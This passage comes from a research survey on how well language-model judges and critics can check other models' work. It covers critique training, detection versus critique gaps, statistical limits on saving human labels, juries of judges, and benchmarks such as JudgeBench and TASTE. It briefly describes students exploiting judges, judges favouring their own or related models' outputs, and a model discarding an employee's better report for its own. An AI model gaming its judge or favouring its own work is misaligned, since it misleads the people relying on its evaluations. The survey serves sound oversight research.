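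Adding critiques raised success by 8.4 points on average over corrected actions alone. The average gain falls to 5.6 points without Nemotron in the online store, where the gain was 27 points. Critiques helped even when the student never saw the right action for its mistakes. Leaving the mistake in the record without a critique made little difference in most cases, so most of the gain seems to have come from the critiques themselves.

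The tests used 60 customer service tasks and 100 shopping tasks, so gaps of two or three points are weak evidence. Gemma 4 31B also helped grade the customer service tasks, which could favour students that had learned from its critiques. The shopping results don't have this problem because success there means buying an item that meets every stated requirement.

This kind of training gives the student less opportunity to exploit a judge, because the critiques are fixed before training begins and the student isn't rewarded for finding new outputs that the teacher would like. It can still learn the teacher's mistakes. When Zeng and colleagues withheld the extra information from the teacher, success on customer service fell by an average of 7.5 points. For both small Gemma students, critiques from this less informed teacher helped less than plain corrected actions from the informed one. The study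 did not train the same agents against a judge's scores, so it can't show which approach works better overall.

The two approaches can also be used in sequence. Zeng and colleagues gave Nemotron 300 steps of reinforcement learning on the customer service tasks. The version already trained on critiques reached a success rate on new tasks about five points higher than the version that started untrained, and it matched that version's best result after about 60 steps. A version that had first imitated the teacher's own successful attempts earned higher rewards in training than the one that started untrained, but ended no better on new tasks.

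In the rows for Gemma 4 31B, the student and the teacher are the same model, so no stronger model was involved. It gained 4.3 points on customer service and 7.9 in the online store from critiques of its own work. But it had access to the correct actions when it wrote those critiques, and Zeng and colleagues did not test whether it could improve itself without that access.

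## Judging a model as strong as the judge

Most of the checkers described so far depend on something more reliable than the generator, such as a person, a stronger model or a program with access to the right answer. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to use as a judge. Reference answers can make up for a weak judge, but there may be nobody who can write them for the hardest questions. Singh and colleagues found that older judges fall behind as generators improve, so they don't solve the problem either. The remaining option is to have a model check its own output or that of an equally strong model.

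### Why checking can be easier than producing

Saunders and colleagues argued in 2022 that recognising an error is often easier than avoiding one, so a model may be able to catch mistakes it failed to avoid. In 3-SAT, one of their test tasks, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a logical formula made of many short clauses. With nine variables there are 512 combinations to search, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the clauses, and a single unsatisfied clause proves it wrong.

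Saunders and colleagues' results on summaries supported this argument. More capable models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise. People found no flaw in fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the strongest models'. But the stronger models also wrote helpful critiques for a larger share of their own flawed summaries, so their ability to criticise improved faster than their ability to write summaries that were hard to criticise. The researchers did not know whether this would continue if both abilities were trained with reinforcement learning, and they saw no reason to treat it as a general law.

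The argument also fails for some tasks. A critique of a plan to stop climate change may include the claim that a carbon tax would reduce investment, and checking this claim could be as hard as assessing the plan.

### Faults that a model detects but doesn't explain

A model might sense that an answer is bad without being able to say why, and a critique would then reveal only part of what the model knows. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities on one scale. The model wrote two answers to each question, and they recorded the quality of

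- an average answer (generation),
- the answer that the model considered less likely to have a flaw (detection), and
- the answer that received the less serious critique, after people had checked whether the critiques were valid (critique).

Suppose 40% of a model's answers are flawless, and choosing by detection raises this to 50% while choosing by critique raises it to 46%. The model can improve on its own work either way, but its critiques leave out some of what it can detect, which accounts for the four-point difference.

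Detection and critique both beat generation, except on tasks the model couldn't do at all. Detection beat critique on summaries and 3-SAT, while critique beat detection on addition and on RACE, a set of reading comprehension questions. As models became more capable, the gap between detection and critique stayed about the same on summaries. It may have narrowed on most of the artificial tasks, but not on RACE, so there was no clear sign that critique catches up with detection.

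The gap is an imperfect measure of hidden knowledge. A detector may respond to a careless annotator's writing style and predict that the summary is flawed without having found a flaw. People also discard invalid critiques before the comparison, which gives critiques an advantage.

McAleese and colleagues later found many cases in which the critic caught a bug that the detector missed. They trained models to predict whether a contractor had planted a bug in a program, then took the 10% of cases where the largest of these detectors was most confidently wrong. CriticGPT caught the planted bug in about 54% of them, so a detector's score is not an upper limit on what a critic can find. But the researchers chose the cases where the detector did worst, so the result doesn't show that critics are better overall. They tentatively concluded that training a detector does not draw out all of a model's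 knowledge.

A more demanding test is whether critiques help people choose a correct solution. McAleese and colleagues sampled many ChatGPT solutions to hard competition problems and paired ones that passed the tests with ones that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct solution in each pair without running either, and some of them saw a critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference.

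The researchers suspected an imbalance in computation, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce a correct solution while the critic had one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early one, run without CriticGPT's search step. The experiment doesn't settle whether a critic with as much computation as the generator would have helped, but it shows that a single quick critique is unreliable when the generator has searched extensively.

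### At best, half the human labels

A developer who doesn't fully trust a judge can have people label a small sample of outputs and use those labels to correct the judge's verdicts on the rest. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) shows how many human labels this can save.

Dorner and colleagues first show why a judge's scores need some correction. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and we use its answers as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, and model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. A disagrees with the key on five questions and B on ten, so A scores 95 and B scores 90. Every improvement on the judge counts as a mistake, so the better model ranks lower. Real models don't improve so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues also tested Llama 3 70B as the source of the answer key for MMLU, a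 multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ranking of the top ten models changed a great deal, although Llama's answers were right 79% of the time.

The correction they study is called prediction-powered inference. If the judge accepts 76% of 10,000 answers, but people accept four percentage points more than the judge does on a labelled sample, the corrected estimate is 80%. In symbols,

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

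where $\tilde{s}$ is the judge's verdict (1 or 0), $s$ is the human label, $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge has seen and $n$ is the number that people have labelled. The first term can be made very precise by running the judge more often. The second still depends on the human sample, which is why unlimited verdicts can't replace the labels. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its verdicts carry little information.

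The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between verdicts and labels. Using the judge is worth at most as much as multiplying the number of human labels by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

Let $b$ be the share of the generator's answers that are right, $p$ the chance that the judge accepts a right answer, and $q$ the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The judge then agrees with the true labels at a rate of $bp + (1-b)q$. Dorner and colleagues prove that if this rate is at least 0.5 but no higher than $b$, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 and $\tau$ is at most 2. A judge that is right at least half the time, but no more often than the generator, can therefore at best halve the number of human labels needed.

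Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time. Without a judge, estimating that rate with a standard error of two percentage points takes 400 human labels. The table shows how many human labels a developer still needs with each of four invented judges, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge.

| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Agreement with true labels | Human labels needed |
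|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80% | 400 |
| 85% | 60% | 80% | 329 |
| 75% | 100% | 80% | 250 |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 107 |

Three of these judges have the same agreement rate, but the one that accepts every answer saves no labels, while the one that never accepts a wrong answer saves 150. At the earlier estimate of \$42 per contractor code review, the judge in the second row would cut a labeling cost of nearly \$17,000 by about \$3,000. Only the last judge, which makes a quarter as many mistakes as the generator, saves more than half of the labels.

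The theorem assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the correction is unbiased, meaning that it gives the true score on average. It also treats the judge as a black box, without modelling which questions are hard for it. Comparing the judge's agreement rate with the generator's accuracy makes most sense when judging is about as hard as answering. If judging is much easier, as in 3-SAT, the judge can be right more often than the generator, and the limit no longer applies. The theorem is about measuring a model's average score and sets no limit on how useful a critique can be to a programmer looking for a bug.

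In experiments on MMLU, the possible saving was often well below a factor of two, and exceeded it only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the possible saving was also below a factor of two for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but not beyond a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

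A saving of less than half can still be worthwhile, and a small sample of human labels also guards against false conclusions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated cases with no real difference. Ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected judge scores showed false differences, while corrected tests kept such errors at the intended rate. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels because, with very few, the correction can do worse than the human labels alone.

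Correcting for a known bias without human labels is riskier. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tried to remove the effect of length from a judge's rankings. On Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per question, the judge found 52% of the top two answers after the correction, down from 58%, because longer answers did rank higher in the reference ranking. That ranking came from GPT-4, which may also favor longer answers, but the paper found the same problem on summaries scored by people.

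### Judges that favour their own answers and their relatives'

A judge's mistakes distort a comparison more when they depend on who wrote the answer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others that people consider equally good. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested for it on news summaries. GPT-4 and Llama 2 could tell their own summaries from those of people and other models more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to recognize their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries increased roughly in proportion. This suggests that recognition contributes to the bias, so hiding the author's name from the judge doesn't remove it.

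Measuring self-preference takes more than one judge. Suppose model A, as a judge, gives its own answers an average of 8.0 and model B's answers 7.0. A's answers may be better. If B gives A's answers 7.6 and its own 7.4, both judges rate A's answers higher, A by 1.0 point and B by 0.2. The 0.8-point difference shows that at least one judge favours its own answers, though only human ratings can show which. *aipsy-judge* (2026) uses a larger version of this design, with judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each grading 3,000 messages by models from all three companies.

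The bias can extend to models trained on the judge's text. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained small models on text written by GPT-4o, Gemini or Llama, then used the same three large models as judges. Each judge tended to favour the small models trained on its own text, although it was poor at recognising their answers. A developer who uses one model both to generate training data and to evaluate the result may therefore measure how closely the trained model resembles the judge. The bias can also occur when the generator and the judge are different models from the same family.

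Even a judge with no preference for its own outputs can approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the model that wrote it. A model that always takes the upper middle value as the median will write the buggy function from the first section and then approve it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to another company's judge may therefore reduce self-preference but leave many shared mistakes undetected.

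These biases vary in strength. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) used two Claude models to label messages that AI agents sent while working with others. Judges from other developers agreed with the Claude judges about as much as the Claude judges agreed with each other, and the Claude labels were too lenient on only one of 52 messages by Claude models. The judges chose from defined labels, which probably leaves less room for taste than asking which answer is better. People also labelled 40 of the messages and differed from the Claude judges on seven. The two judges had agreed with each other on four of those seven, so their agreement did not guarantee that people would choose the same label.

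### What a jury gains and loses

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can combine the votes of several. This helps less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If half of each judge's errors are instead on questions that all of them get wrong, the majority is right about 87% of the time, and adding more judges with the same shared errors cannot raise that above 90%.

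Voting also assumes that the judges measure the same thing. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) had seven judges decide whether responses to harmful requests were safe. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of about 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance. Some judges assessed whether the model had complied with the request, while others checked for content on a list of hazards. A majority vote among such judges can hide a disagreement about what counts as harmful. Agreement can be low among general-purpose models too. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three open models gave the same label to only about 22% of roughly 280,000 responses.

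Requiring every judge to approve an answer makes sense when accepting a bad answer does more harm than rejecting a good one. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (Ullah and Serwadda, 2026) tested this rule on database queries. Fifteen open models wrote SQL queries for 82 requests about an online shop, and the researchers counted a query as correct if it gave the same results as a human-written one on ten different databases. The six best models then judged the 492 queries they had written, in every possible jury of one to six members.

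| Jury size | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | Nearly all, by the most lenient judges | Over 60%, by the same judges |
| Two or three | Just under 100%, by the best juries | Under about 60%, by the same juries |
| Four or five | Noticeably fewer | Low for most juries |

Ullah and Serwadda recommend small juries of strong models, but they report that juries of two or three improved the results only slightly. If three judges each accepted 60% of wrong queries independently, all three would accept only 22% of them, so the small gain suggests that the judges share errors. Larger juries accepted far fewer wrong queries, but each added member could also veto a correct one, which then went to a person for review. The false acceptance rates are also uncertain, because five of the six models wrote almost every query correctly, leaving few wrong ones to judge.

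The choice of jury members mattered as much as their number, and the best jury for one generator was not always the best for another. The strongest models judged their own queries well, but CodeLlama 34B, the weakest of the six, could not distinguish its correct queries from its incorrect ones.

### Hard questions with known answers

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tests strong judges with pairs of answers to difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Each pair contains a right and a wrong answer by the same model. GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance on pairs it had written itself, which shows how hard it can be for a model to check work at the limit of its ability.

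Judges have improved a great deal since then. In the comparison with Salesforce's FARE judges described earlier, GPT-5 chose correctly in both answer orders on 84.9% of JudgeBench pairs. But GPT-5 is much stronger than the model that wrote those answers, so its high score shows that it can judge a weaker model's answers. Testing whether it can judge a model as strong as itself would require new pairs written by GPT-5.

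### Expert work without an answer key

Some professional judgments have no known answer and can only be compared with the opinions of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experts would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests miss. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

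One expert's initial preference matched another's 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that an expert held with strong confidence after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 strong-confidence pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimate that another expert would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time.

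The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, but only 48% with low reasoning effort. The other models were all close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the order of the models is unreliable. The gap between Fable 5 and the experts is better supported. Fable 5 is also newer than the model that wrote the proposals, so this task was easier than judging a model of equal strength.

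Some errors occurred because models focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, which the instructions told them not to do. This happened often when both proposals addressed the same question. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy, much closer to the experts.

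A reader's comment on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that neither the researchers nor the model had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search. More time might change both the researchers' preferences and the models' predictions, so 77% is better understood as the agreement between quick expert opinions than as the accuracy of careful ones.

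Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although Baig and colleagues rank both among the strongest models on general agent benchmarks.

*EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, uses human experts instead of a model as judges. It separately tested one frontier model as a judge and found biases already known from other studies. But the human evaluation becomes harder to extend as new models appear, because the original experts are no longer available and a new group would give different scores.

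Self-preference is also harder to notice in work that has no answer key. Suppose a company asks a model to choose between a report the model wrote and one an employee wrote, and experienced staff would prefer the employee's. A model that favours its own output would discard the better report, and the company would find out only if someone read both.
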